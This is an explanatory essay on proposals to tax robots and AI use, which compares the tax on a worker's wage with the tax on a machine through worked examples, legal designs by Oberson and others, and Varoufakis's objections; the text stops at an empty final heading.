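# Taxing the work of machines like the work of people

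## The proposal and the taxes it starts from

A machine labour tax is a tax on firms for the work their machines do, whether the machine is a robot arm on an assembly line or a program that answers customers' letters. Most people know it as the robot tax. The idea became widely known in February 2017, when the news site Quartz asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, what he thought of taxing factories that install robots. In the interview, published as *Bill Gates* (Delaney, 2017), Gates gave the example of a person who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory and pays income tax and social security tax on the earnings. If a robot comes in to do the same thing, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level".

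US federal law has no such tax. The size of the change Gates proposed depends on how much tax the government now collects on a wage and on a machine.

### What the state collects on a wage and on a machine

If the $50,000 is a salary, the worker pays income tax on it, and the tax rises with pay. A single American without children or other income owes the federal government roughly $3,800 on that sum at 2026 rates. Payroll tax is a separate tax on the wage, and in the United States it mostly funds Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The employer withholds 7.65%, or $3,825, from the worker's pay and adds the same amount of its own, which the worker never sees on a payslip. So the worker costs the firm $53,825 and takes home about $42,400 before any state taxes, and the federal government collects the difference of nearly $11,500.

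The firm also pays federal corporate income tax, at a rate of 21%, on its profit, which is its revenue after deducting its costs. Wages and the price of a machine are both costs, so a profitable firm saves 21 cents of tax on every dollar it spends on either, but the timing can differ. A firm deducts a wage in the year it pays it. The traditional rule for a machine spreads the deduction over the years the machine will last, and a tax saving six years from now is worth less than the same saving today. Current US law instead lets the firm deduct the whole cost in the year of purchase, under a provision known as 100% bonus depreciation. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee proposed in August 2026 to end this and other federal tax incentives for data centres.

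Under the corporate tax, the immediate write-off only brings machines level with wages, which firms could always deduct at once. Supporters of a machine labour tax often present the write-off as the heart of the unfairness, which is not quite right, because the machine's advantage comes from avoiding the $11,500 of payroll and income tax. The state still collects some tax when a robot replaces the worker. Suppose the robot costs $30,000 a year, all in. The firm's profit then rises by $23,825, and it owes about $5,000 more in corporate tax, so long as competitors do not force it to pass the saving on to customers. The people who build and service the robot also pay tax on their wages. But the extra corporate tax replaces less than half of what the worker's wage brought in. For the economy as a whole, economists compare effective tax rates, the share of what a firm pays for labour or capital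 that goes to the state after all taxes and deductions. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the rate at 25.5% for labour and 5% for software and equipment.

Economists use the word incidence to describe who ends up poorer because of a tax, and that may not be whoever sends it in. An employer sends its half of the payroll tax to the Treasury, but if it offers lower wages to make up for the cost, the worker bears that half as well. Similarly, a carmaker could cover a charge on its robots by raising the price of its cars.

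The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to the owners of machines, buildings, patents and other capital. A government that gets most of its revenue from wage taxes depends on that share not falling. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) sees a real risk that the American economy will grow while its tax base shrinks, because current law taxes capital more lightly than labour.

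### Which jobs a tax can affect

Economists often study automation with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice. The firm gives each task to labour or to capital, whichever is cheaper. Automation means that a task passes from a person to a machine or program. In this model, a tax affects jobs only where it changes whether labour or capital is cheaper.

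For example, a hypothetical worker earns $20 an hour and costs the firm $21.53 once the employer's half of the payroll tax is included. If a machine can do the task for $21, the firm buys the machine, although it costs a dollar more than the worker's wage. The payroll tax has caused the automation in this case, and any charge on the machine above 53 cents an hour would make the worker the cheaper option again. If the machine instead costs $10 an hour, the figure that Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, compares with a worker on $20, the charge would have to exceed $11.53, more than the machine itself costs, before the firm kept the worker. A smaller charge would raise money without saving the job.

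The same reasoning applies to software, though there are no robots to count. AI models process their work in tokens, units of text or data that are often only part of a word, and companies bill for that work by the token. A token tax is a tax on AI use, charged per token or as a percentage of what the tokens cost. The terms "robot" and "token" are both less precise than they sound. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asks: "What counts as one robot?"

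### Earlier calls for a machine tax

Senator Joseph O'Mahoney introduced a bill in the US Senate to tax automation in 1940, long before Gates called for such a tax. A longer debate took place in West Germany, where the labour minister Herbert Ehrenberg started it in the late 1970s, and in Austria, where the social affairs minister and trade unionist Alfred Dallinger took up the cause in 1983. Opponents called the ministers' proposal a robot tax, although it was unlike one.

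Dallinger proposed that employers' social contributions, the European counterpart of payroll tax, be a percentage of a firm's value added instead of its wage bill. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so it includes both wages and profits. If two firms each add €10 million of value a year, but one has a wage bill of €7 million and the other, which relies more on machines, has a wage bill of €3 million, a 20% contribution on wages takes €1.4 million from the first and €0.6 million from the second. A 10% levy on value added raises the same total but takes €1 million from each. Under this levy, a firm no longer cuts its contribution by replacing a worker with a machine, and officials don't have to define what a robot is.

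According to the Austrian magazine Quart (2016), Dallinger wanted a lasting source of money for the welfare state, not more money. His opponents called his proposal a "Maschinensteuer" (machine tax) and denounced him as a machine-breaker. In Germany the motives were more mixed. Scherf's study of employers' pension contributions, *Die beschäftigungspolitische und fiskalische Problematik der Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Rentenversicherung*, describes a debate that mixed arguments about jobs with arguments about public finance. Supporters of the change feared that contributions on wages would push firms into labour-saving investment and so raise unemployment. Austrians were still discussing the levy more than thirty years after Dallinger proposed it.

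### The European Parliament and Gates's second attempt

The European Parliament came to the subject through a report on who is liable when a robot causes damage. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report for the others to vote on. In her draft of 31 May 2016, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), she warned that social security systems might not survive the spread of robots if the basis of taxation stayed the same. She suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, "for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions", but she did not propose a tax. An annex would have required firms to disclose the number of smart robots they used, the social contributions they saved by using robots in place of staff, and the share of their revenue from robotics and AI. She also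 urged member states to consider a general basic income.

On 16 February 2017 a majority of liberals and conservatives removed the passage on basic income and a robot tax to pay for it. The vote was 328 to 286, according to *European Parliament* in the Italian newspaper il manifesto. The rest of the text passed. Prodhan (2017), reporting for Reuters, put the final vote at 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. On employment, members asked the European Commission only to monitor job trends and their effect on social security, and to support digital skills. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, welcomed the defeat of the tax, which it said would have harmed competitiveness and employment. Delvaux complained that her colleagues had "refused to take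 account of possible negative consequences on the job market".

Gates returned to the subject on 26 August 2026 in a blog essay of nearly 6,000 words, this time asking for a tax on AI tokens as well as on robots. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Gates compares an employer who hires a worker and pays payroll tax with one who buys a robot and writes it off. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he wrote. He expects people to work fewer hours and pay less income tax just as more of them need retraining and support. He also wants to spare uses of AI that make medicine and education cheaper, and in answer to critics he accepts "a little inefficiency" to keep people in work.

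In 2017 Gates proposed setting the tax on a robot by the tax on a worker, which implies a large tax. In 2026 he hopes only to "slow the rush away from human labor a little", which a small tax might do.

### Revenue, tax bias and the pace of automation

Gates gives three reasons: the state needs the money, present taxes favour machines, and automation is going too fast. Most supporters, like Gates, treat these as one argument, but they are different aims, and someone who held only one of them would often choose a different tax.

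The revenue argument starts from the government's reliance on taxing wages. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, estimates that labour taxes provide two-thirds of US federal revenue, while Ramzanali puts the share at about three-quarters. The gap probably comes from how each treats the parts of income tax that do not fall on wages. If those receipts shrink, the government needs another broad source of revenue, but that source need not be machines. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings in January 2026, argue that taxes on robots or computing power would discourage the investment that makes the economy richer, and compare them to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that warns against writing tax law for "outlandish" AI scenarios, would shift taxation towards consumption whatever AI does. Pringle (2026),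 in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*, reports that Gates himself now thinks a tax on billionaires will be necessary to deal with inequality in the age of AI.

One reply to this concerns timing. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on profits would collect nothing from them while their customers were laying people off. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, makes this a main argument for taxing AI directly, since the revenue would rise with use. It is a good argument for some tax on AI sales, but a weaker one for matching the tax to the worker who lost the job.

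People who object to the tax bias want equal treatment, and a new tax is only one way to achieve it. Cutting payroll tax or ending the immediate write-off would also narrow the gap. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni would "sign the robot tax tomorrow" because of the bias alone, although he rejects Gates's other two proposals, for new institutions and for jobs that only people may hold. Once the machine and the worker carry the same tax, going further would create a bias the other way. Cutting payroll tax is perhaps the simplest remedy, but it makes the revenue problem worse.

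The goal of slowing the replacement of workers sets no such limit on the tax. Someone who thinks a town needs ten years to absorb the loss of its warehouse jobs may want machines to be taxed more than people during that time. They might also prefer to charge employers for dismissals, since a robot in a newly built factory has displaced nobody in particular. The exemption Gates wants for medicine and education fits this goal, because the case for it rests on weighing the good a machine does against the job it takes. It fits badly with equal treatment, because a machine that takes over a hospital technician's work escapes payroll tax just as a welding robot does.

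Casar has all three aims. His tax would raise money, offset the payroll tax that a firm saves by automating, and "shift incentives to save jobs". There is some logic to combining them, since the state keeps the wage taxes if the firm keeps the worker and collects on the machine if it does not. But one rate has to serve for every task, and the prices in the task model show why that is difficult. At 53 cents an hour, the tax removes the bias at the margin, but the $10 machine still replaces the worker. At $12, it saves that worker's job, collects nothing on the task, and stops a great many machines that would have replaced people under any neutral tax system.

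### The place of automation taxes among the ways to tax AI

This proposal is a small part of the field. In an October 2026 paper, Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI, sorted by what they tax and who pays, without recommending any of them.

| Group | Number of taxes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre taxes | 10 | Operators, owners and investors; cloud providers |
| Chip taxes | 2 | Data centre operators; chip importers and exporters |
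| Data taxes | 3 | AI model makers, platforms, data brokers |
| AI company and product taxes | 10 | AI companies and the businesses that use their products |
| Automation taxes | 4 | Employers |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals, heirs |

The four automation taxes are a robot tax, labour-capital tax parity, a layoff tax and a displaced worker surcharge. Parity is listed separately from the robot tax, as the argument about bias would suggest. Ramzanali puts the token tax with the taxes on AI companies and their products, so the two taxes that Gates asks for together belong to different groups, with different payers. An employer who replaces a clerk with software would pay a robot tax directly, if the definition of a robot included software, but might bear a token tax only through higher prices from the AI company.

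Campaigners can cite two polls from 2026 in their favour. A June survey for Working Families Power found that 69% of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, and using the money to support workers. An October survey for Project 270 found that 64% of voters in battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

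## How much more tax falls on a worker than on a machine

The tax rates that the MIT Stone Center published in October 2026, 25.5% for labour and 5% for software and equipment, come from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* calculated them from national accounts and tax statistics. The two rates are shares of different amounts. The labour rate is a share of everything a firm pays for a worker, while the capital rate is a share of the return on a machine after subtracting depreciation.

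### What counts as tax on a worker

A firm pays for a worker in salary and in benefits, such as contributions to a health plan. Acemoglu and colleagues work out how much of that total is worth something to the worker and treat the rest as tax. From the salary they subtract payroll tax at 15.3%, the employer's and employee's halves together. They also subtract income tax at about 10%, the average for people below the 95th percentile of income, because most jobs at risk of automation belong to people in the middle of the range. Benefits are free of tax, but workers would often rather have the money. Drawing on earlier studies, the economists assume that a dollar of benefits is worth 65 cents to the worker, and they count the other 35 cents as tax:

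labour rate = (salary × (15.3% + 10%) + benefits × 35%) ÷ (salary + benefits)

The extra tax on a worker is 25.5%. About three points come from the discount on benefits, which is not money paid to the Treasury. The remaining 22.5% is close to the 21% that the federal government collects on the $50,000 worker described earlier.

The higher figure of 33.5% includes welfare payments that stop when someone takes a job. Acemoglu and colleagues use an estimate that each person out of work cost the government an average of $4,900 a year between 2010 and 2016, roughly 8% of average compensation. For someone who would otherwise live on benefits, losing them works like a tax on the job. Counting these payments makes less sense for a worker who would quickly find another job.

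Both figures are averages, and the rate varies widely with pay. In *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020), the law professor Daniel Hemel put the federal tax on the first dollars earned by a parent of two at about minus 26%, because a tax credit for low earners outweighed the payroll tax. The rate on the highest salaries was about 40%. A machine that replaces a low-paid parent may therefore replace a worker the government subsidises.

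### What counts as tax on a machine

Economists measure the tax on a machine by comparing how much it must earn with and without taxes to satisfy its investors. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and loses 15% of that value each year, and its investors want a 4% return. These numbers are close to those in the 2020 paper. Without taxes, the machine must earn $19,000 a year, which is $15,000 to cover the wear and $4,000 for the investors.

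Now add a corporate tax of 21% and nothing else. The required earnings become

price × (return + wear) × (1 − z × 21%) ÷ (1 − 21%)

where z is the value today of the tax deductions the firm gets for each dollar it spends on the machine. A slower schedule means a lower z.

| How the firm deducts the $100,000 | z | Required earnings per year | Return after wear | Tax as a share of that return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
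| In step with the wear | 0.79 | $20,063 | $5,063 | 21% |
| On a faster schedule | 0.90 | $19,505 | $4,505 | 11% |
| All at once | 1.00 | $19,000 | $4,000 | 0% |
| All at once, with borrowed money | 1.00 | $18,160 | $3,160 | −27% |

With the immediate write-off, the corporate tax cancels out, because the government in effect pays 21% of the machine's price and later takes 21% of what it earns. If the firm borrows to buy the machine, it also deducts the interest, so a 4% loan costs it only 3.16% and the effective tax rate falls below zero.

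Acemoglu and colleagues add the taxes that investors pay on dividends, capital gains and interest. These taxes are low on average, partly because households and the nonprofits that serve them directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, down from 58% in 1981. Most of the other shares are held in funds and accounts that owe no further tax. The economists repeat the calculation for businesses that pay no corporate tax, and for investment financed by debt as well as by shares. They then average the results, weighting each kind of business by how much it invests.

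### The rates since 2000

By this method, the tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. About half of the drop came from faster deductions. Congress introduced a partial immediate write-off in 2002 to stimulate the economy, raised and lowered it several times, and set it at 100% for 2018 to 2022. It fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and was due to end in 2027, but Congress permanently restored the full write-off in 2025.

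The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives newer estimates. The restored write-off cut the rate on equipment owned by corporations from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on packaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. These rates assume that the firm borrows about a third of the money it invests. With the write-off, the rates on equipment and software are 9.3% and 7.8% if shareholders supply all the money, and −21.2% and −23.3% if lenders do, according to the service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025).

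The service models only investment, so the labour side of the comparison still comes from the 2020 paper. That is probably not a serious problem, since the payroll tax rate has not changed and the 21% that the $50,000 worker pays at 2026 rates is in line with that paper.

Corporate tax payments are now falling while profits soar. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) attributes much of the drop to spending on chips and data centres that qualifies for the 2025 tax breaks. Write-offs would be expected to reduce tax payments during an investment boom, but the drop exaggerates the government's loss. The economist Eric Zwick, in a comment published with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, points out that bonus depreciation changes when a firm takes its deductions, not how much it deducts. A company that deducts a data centre's chips this year cannot deduct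 them again, and will pay more tax later unless it keeps buying.

### Why the write-off alone does not favour machines

The law scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider argued in 2018 that some robots cost more than a worker before tax but less after tax. They compared a $100,000 robot that lasts seven years with an employee who earns $100,000 over those seven years. In the first year, the firm can deduct most of the robot's price but only a seventh of the wages, so the robot's deductions are worth more.

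Hemel replies that the two do not cost the same before tax. At an interest rate of 10%, the worker's $14,286 a year for seven years is worth $69,549 today, so the fair comparison is with a robot at that price. With a 21% corporate tax, a firm that buys the $69,549 robot and writes it off saves $14,605 in tax immediately. If it hires the worker instead, it saves $3,000 a year for seven years, which is also worth $14,605 today. The $100,000 robot costs more than the worker before tax and still costs more after tax, at $79,000 compared with about $54,900.

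Without the write-off, slower deductions would put the machine at a disadvantage. If the firm had to deduct the $69,549 evenly over seven years, its tax saving would be worth about $10,160, some $4,400 less than the saving on the wages.

Borrowing, however, does favour the machine. A firm usually pays wages out of its sales as the work is done, but it pays for a machine years before the machine has brought in enough to cover its price, and often borrows to do so. It can then deduct both the machine's price and the interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes this as a subsidy for debt-financed data centres that also raises financial risk. The law caps interest deductions at 30% of a company's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, but the cap rarely limits what companies deduct, and the Congressional Research Service assumes that corporations deduct about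 98% of their interest.

### AI bought as a service

Most companies that use AI do not own the chips it runs on. They pay a subscription or a price per token, and they generally deduct that fee in the year they incur it, as they do wages or electricity. The write-off therefore goes to the cloud company that buys the chips, and its customers benefit only if competition forces token prices down.

The fee still differs from a wage because nobody owes payroll tax on it. The government collects tax on the AI company's profits, if there are any, and on its staff's pay. It may even subsidize building the model, since much of the cost of developing AI models probably counts as research. Research and development qualifies for both an immediate deduction and a tax credit, and the Congressional Research Service puts its effective tax rate at −47.2%.

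### How much more a machine can cost

The 5% tax on a machine applies only to its return, which is about a fifth of its yearly cost, while the 25.5% tax on a worker applies to all of the worker's compensation. Dividing the 95% left of the machine's return by the 74.5% left of the worker's compensation therefore doesn't show that a machine can cost 28% more before tax and still compete. Acemoglu and colleagues note that they could have used the return before wear as the base, but they kept the narrower one to match the evidence on how investors respond to taxes.

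With a 5% tax on its return, the $100,000 machine must earn about $19,210 a year, of which $210 is tax. A part-time worker who costs the firm the same $19,210 receives pay and benefits worth about $14,310. Because the two cost the same, the firm has no reason to prefer either one. Without taxes, the machine would cost $19,000 and the worker, if they accepted the same pay and benefits, would cost $14,310. The machine can therefore cost 33% more than the worker before tax and still cost the firm the same after tax.

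The same sum with other rates gives these results:

| Tax on labour | Tax on the machine's return | How much more the machine can cost before tax |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5% | 5%, after the 2017 law | 33% |
| 25.5% | 20%, as in 2000 | 28% |
| 25.5% | 25.5%, equal to labour | 25% |
| 33.5%, with lost welfare payments | 5% | 49% |
| 21.3%, federal tax on a $50,000 wage | 3.3%, the 2025 estimate | 26% |

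Most of the machine's advantage comes from the tax on wages. Cuts to capital taxes since 2000 raised the advantage only from 28% to 33%. Setting the two headline rates equal would still leave it at 25%, because a tax on the return does not apply to most of a machine's cost. To close the gap, a government would have to cut taxes on wages or tax the machine's whole cost, as a machine labour tax could.

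### Reasons the gap may be smaller

These results assume that the worker would want the same take-home pay if there were no taxes. Hemel doubts this, citing a survey of tax research in which the standard view is that employees bear the whole payroll tax through lower wages. If so, the worker costs the firm no more than they would without the tax, so the tax gives the firm no reason to automate. *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster automation, makes the same objection.

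The objection is serious, but it holds only if people work just as much for less pay. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the share of pay that workers keep leads them to work 0.7% more. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz, in another comment on their paper, suspects that the true response is weaker. Employers also cannot pass the tax on to someone who already earns the minimum wage. ITIF argues in the same paper that wages rarely fall, which fits awkwardly with its view of the payroll tax. Employers could, however, pass the tax on over several years by giving smaller raises. If workers and firms split the whole labour tax evenly, the machine's advantage shrinks from 33% to about 13%.

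People who pay more into Social Security receive larger pensions, up to a point, so Hemel suggests that payroll tax is partly a compulsory contribution to a pension plan. On a $50,000 wage, the Social Security part is $6,200. If the worker valued every dollar of it as savings, the federal tax on the job would fall from 21% to about 10% of what the firm pays, and the machine could cost only about 10% more. That assumption is extreme, but the tax would still fall noticeably if the worker valued only half of the $6,200 as savings.

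This point is stronger in much of Europe, where taxes on work are higher. In OECD figures for 2024, income tax and social contributions took about 48% of what an average single worker cost a German employer, compared with about 30% in the United States. If Germany taxed the return on the $100,000 machine at 20%, the machine could cost roughly 80% more before tax than the German worker. But German pensions are tied more closely to contributions than American ones, so more of the 48% is deferred pay.

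Part of a machine's price also goes to wages, which are taxed. Hemel gives the example of a bar that replaces its bartenders with robots. Much of what the bar pays goes to the engineers who designed the robots, and engineers tend to pay higher tax rates than bartenders. If 60% of the $100,000 machine's price is wages taxed at 25.5%, the advantage drops from 33% to about 12%. Acemoglu and colleagues leave these taxes out of their rates. The argument is weaker for an imported robot, whose makers pay their taxes abroad, and for software, since selling one more copy takes almost no extra work.

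The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* rejects the comparison. It puts the top federal rate at about 40% for both labour and capital, with average rates about half that, and attributes the apparent gap mostly to accounting timing. The top rates are similar, since a company pays 21% on its profit and a rich shareholder can owe another 23.8% on what is left. But the effective rates above are for a machine that only just breaks even. If the $100,000 machine earned $30,000 a year instead of $19,000, the firm would pay the full 21% on the extra $11,000, even with the write-off.

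Cato's rates therefore better reflect what the government collects from very profitable machines. But as the task model implies, taxes change the decision to automate only where a machine and a worker cost nearly the same, and in those cases the low effective rate is the relevant one.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel is also sceptical of the 25% and 5% figures, and cites the economists who commented on the 2020 paper. Citing them this way overstates their disagreement about the rates. Zwick worried that the paper had not fully allowed for the taxes that follow a write-off, but he thought it fairly uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital had fallen. Katz accepted that labour was taxed at a much higher rate. They objected mainly to the optimal rates the paper derived.

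### Whether the two rates should be equal

Hemel shows that whether a gap in tax rates counts as a bias depends on the standard used for comparison. If two people each earn $10 and pay 40% tax, each has $6 left. One spends it straight away, and the other saves it for a year at 10% interest. Under a full income tax, the saver also pays 40% on the 60 cents of interest and ends up with $6.36. A consumption tax leaves the interest alone, so the saver ends up with $6.60. Current US law falls somewhere in between because it taxes most returns on capital at a reduced rate. It therefore favours capital compared with an income tax and penalises it compared with a consumption tax.

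This is a good reason to be careful with the word "bias", but both ideals still tax the worker's wage, and neither puts a comparable charge on the whole cost of the machine. Whether that pushes firms towards machines again depends on how far wages fall in response to the tax and on how much taxed work goes into making the machine.

ITIF argues that taxing workers and machines equally would be inefficient. When a firm buys new equipment, other firms learn from it, for example when an employee who knows the machine changes jobs. ITIF cites research suggesting that the buyer captures only about half of the total return, which would mean that a neutral tax system leads to too little investment. On the $100,000 machine, the other half would be worth about $4,000 a year to other firms. This is nearly as much as the $4,690 by which taxes favour the machine, so if the estimate held for every machine,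 it would justify most of the gap.

The claim probably does not hold for every machine. ITIF concedes that critics have challenged one of the earliest studies behind it, by Lawrence Summers and Brad DeLong. ITIF's strongest examples are of information technology, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. A supermarket that installs one more self-checkout till teaches its competitors very little, yet it gets the same write-off as a firm trying something new.

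ITIF also argues that the savings from automation return to the economy as lower prices, higher wages or profits, and create jobs elsewhere. Zwick notes that companies that bought more equipment because of the write-off also tended to raise their total wage bill. The tax gap remains, but both points make it harder to infer from it that lightly taxed machines reduce employment.

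## Charging firms the tax a replaced worker would have paid

The most literal way to carry out Gates's 2017 proposal is to work out how much tax the replaced worker paid and collect that sum from the firm. A government could charge the firm every year while the machine runs, or once, when the worker leaves. A yearly charge needs an imputed wage, a hypothetical salary that the tax office assigns to the machine. A one-off charge doesn't need this, but someone has to show that the machine caused the worker to lose the job.

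### Two legal designs

Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, designed the best-known yearly charge. In *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps*, he suggests an income tax on the "imputed hypothetical salary" that robots would earn if they were people doing equivalent work. The robot's owner or the employer would pay it at first, but the robot might become the taxpayer if technology and law developed far enough. An article on the Swiss legal site CDBF describes the same design and adds that governments could charge social security contributions on the hypothetical salary. Both mention a simpler alternative, a flat sum that roughly reflects the robot's value to the firm.

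Oberson's two stages come from the principle, common in European tax law, that people should be taxed according to their ability to pay. A robot that owns nothing has no such ability and could pay only with money from its owner, so making the robot the taxpayer would change little until robots could own property.

Switzerland has long taxed homeowners on the rent their homes would fetch, which is a precedent for taxing imputed income. The tax office can estimate that rent from similar flats nearby, but if every firm in a trade uses robots, there are no human wages left for comparison. Homeowners also disliked paying tax on money they never received, and in September 2025 Swiss voters chose to abolish the tax.

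Oberson also writes that the imputed income would correspond to the economic advantage of using robots instead of people, which is smaller than the full salary that Gates's comparison implies. The robot in the first section costs $30,000 a year and replaces a worker who costs the firm $53,825. The imputed salary is $50,000, but the advantage is only $23,825, and corporate tax already takes 21% of that.

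Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, the American law scholars who argued that tax deductions favour robots, wanted a tax system neutral between robots and people. Their 2018 article, *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, proposes several measures that a government could combine. It could refuse firms the deduction for automated workers, give them tax relief for human workers or raise the corporate tax rate. It could also introduce an automation tax modelled on unemployment insurance, or a corporate self-employment tax.

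The corporate self-employment tax is the closest to Oberson's idea. Self-employed Americans pay both halves of the payroll tax because they have no employer to pay one of them. By analogy, a company that uses machines to do its work would pay a substitute for the payroll tax it avoids. Abbott and Bogenschneider suggested identifying such companies by comparing their profits with what they pay their staff, so that no one has to assign a salary to each robot.

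### The charge on a $50,000 job

The yearly charge is a simple product:

charge = reference wage × wage-tax rate × share of the job taken over

For Gates's factory worker, the reference wage is $50,000. At 2026 federal rates, a single person without children pays no income tax on the first $16,100, 10% on the next $12,400 and 12% on the remaining $21,500, which comes to $3,820. Payroll tax at 15.3% adds $7,650. A firm whose robot takes over the whole job would owe the total of $11,470, or 22.9% of the wage.

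The robot then costs $41,470 a year instead of $30,000, which is still $12,355 less than the worker, so the firm buys it. Assuming the firm can deduct the charge as it deducts wages, it would keep the worker only if the robot's cost before the charge exceeded the worker's take-home pay of $42,355. The charge in effect makes the firm compare the robot's cost with what the worker receives instead of with the worker's full cost, including the tax. Equal treatment should mean making that comparison. But the charge goes a little too far, because part of the robot's price is wages that have already been taxed.

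The full charge more than replaces the lost revenue. The firm's profit still rises by $12,355, so it also pays about $2,600 more in corporate tax. The government gets about $14,070 from the robot, compared with $11,470 from the worker. A charge of about $8,200 would keep revenue the same. If the worker finds another job at the same pay, the government collects wage tax on that job too, and the whole charge is extra revenue.

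The rate also depends on the worker's family. A worker on the same $50,000 with two children and a spouse who does not earn owes no federal income tax, because of a larger deduction and the child tax credit. The firm would pay at most $7,650 to replace that worker, about a third less than to replace a single colleague on the same wage. To avoid making parents cheaper to replace, the tax office would have to use a standard rate for each wage level, and the charge would no longer be the tax that particular worker paid.

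### Varoufakis's three objections

In *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis*, the economist and former Greek finance minister imagines Ken, who drives a large harvester for a farmer called Luke. Luke replaces Ken with Nexus, a robot that can drive it. Nexus has no income, so the only way to mimic an income tax is to charge Luke the tax Ken paid on his last annual income. Varoufakis sees three problems with this tax.

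He first points out that Ken's pay would have changed if he had kept the job. The tax office and Luke would end up arguing over how much it would have risen or fallen, with no facts to settle the matter. For example, if Ken earned $50,000 and would have had a 3% raise every year, he would be earning about $67,200 after ten years, and the yearly charge at the same rate would be about $15,400 instead of $11,470.

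The law could solve this problem by tying the reference wage to an official index of average pay, as US Social Security does when it calculates pensions. The result would be arbitrary in Ken's case, but tax law has many such conventions, including depreciation schedules that assume all machines of one kind last equally long. It is harder to decide when the charge should end. Ken might have retired in three years or left for a better job in one, while Nexus or its successor could drive the harvester for decades.

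His second objection is that some machines will do work that no person has ever done, so there is no earlier salary to refer to. Oberson's wording partly deals with this because it refers to equivalent human work, not to a particular person. A tax inspector could assign a driver's wage to an entirely new model of self-driving lorry. But some machine work, such as etching the circuits of a computer chip, has no human equivalent because no one could do it by hand.

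The last objection is that it would be unfair to make Luke pay the tax for Nexus but not for the harvester, which replaced far more farmhands. Varoufakis thinks that only greater autonomy could justify the difference, and that a machine is truly autonomous only if it is conscious. He adds that if Nexus were conscious, it should get wages and the vote as well as being taxed.

Consciousness seems too strict a test. A law could define an autonomous machine as one that works without a person at the controls, and regulators already make similar distinctions for self-driving cars. However, a definition based on autonomy would not match the tax to the lost wages. A supermarket's self-checkout till is not autonomous, since customers do the scanning, yet it can replace a cashier. The unfairness Varoufakis describes would remain even if everyone agreed on what counted as autonomous.

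He also rejects a one-time tax when Luke buys the robot, because makers would build Nexus into the harvester and leave nothing separate to tax. Instead, he would put a portion of companies' newly issued shares in a public trust and pay the dividends equally to all citizens.

### Hard cases

The formula doesn't specify whether the tax is based on the workers the firm dismissed or on the amount of human work the machine now does. Both methods give $11,470 when one robot replaces one assembler, but they give different amounts in other cases. All the cases here use the $50,000 wage.

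| Case | Yearly charge, counting dismissed workers | Yearly charge, counting equivalent human work |
|---|---|---|
| A machine does the work of ten people, whom the firm dismisses | $114,700 | $114,700 |
| The same machine later triples its output | $114,700 | $344,100 |
| Software takes a third of a clerk's tasks, and the clerk stays | $0 | $3,823 |
| A new factory opens with one robot and has never had an assembler | $0 | $11,470 |
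| A farm uses a harvester that does the work of twenty people, whom farms stopped hiring long ago | $0 | $229,400 |

In the first case, the charge recovers the tax on ten lost wages, and the firm can probably afford it, since those ten people cost it $538,250 a year. The trouble starts when output grows because the machine makes the product cheaper and customers buy more of it. At the old price, no one would have hired the other twenty people, so the government has lost no tax on their wages.

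This problem is extreme for software. Suppose human translators charge 10 cents a word and a website translates a million words a day for free. At human prices the work would cost $100,000 a day, so at 22.9% the website would owe about $22,900 in tax each day. Almost all of that text would go untranslated if people had to translate it. An imputed wage measures what people would have charged for the work, which can be far more than the work is worth to anyone.

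Automating a third of the clerk's tasks need not reduce tax revenue. If the clerk stays on full pay and does other things, the government still collects $11,470 on the wage, yet the firm is charged $3,823 even though it has dismissed nobody. If the firm instead cuts the clerk's hours and pay by a third, the government loses about $4,550, because the last dollars of pay are taxed at a higher rate than the first. The formula would recover too much in the first case and too little in the second. Most office software takes over parts of jobs, so these cases would be common.

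If the charge depends on dismissals, a new firm pays nothing, while an older rival using the same robot for the same task pays $11,470 a year because it once employed someone. Over time the new firm would undercut its rival, whose remaining workers would lose their jobs too. Basing the charge on equivalent human work would treat both firms equally, but it would also tax the harvester and every automatic lift and telephone exchange. A government could exempt machines installed before a certain date, but the firms that automated earliest would then keep untaxed machines while their competitors paid, and the law would need a rule for what happens when an exempt machine wears out.

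### Repairs to the formula

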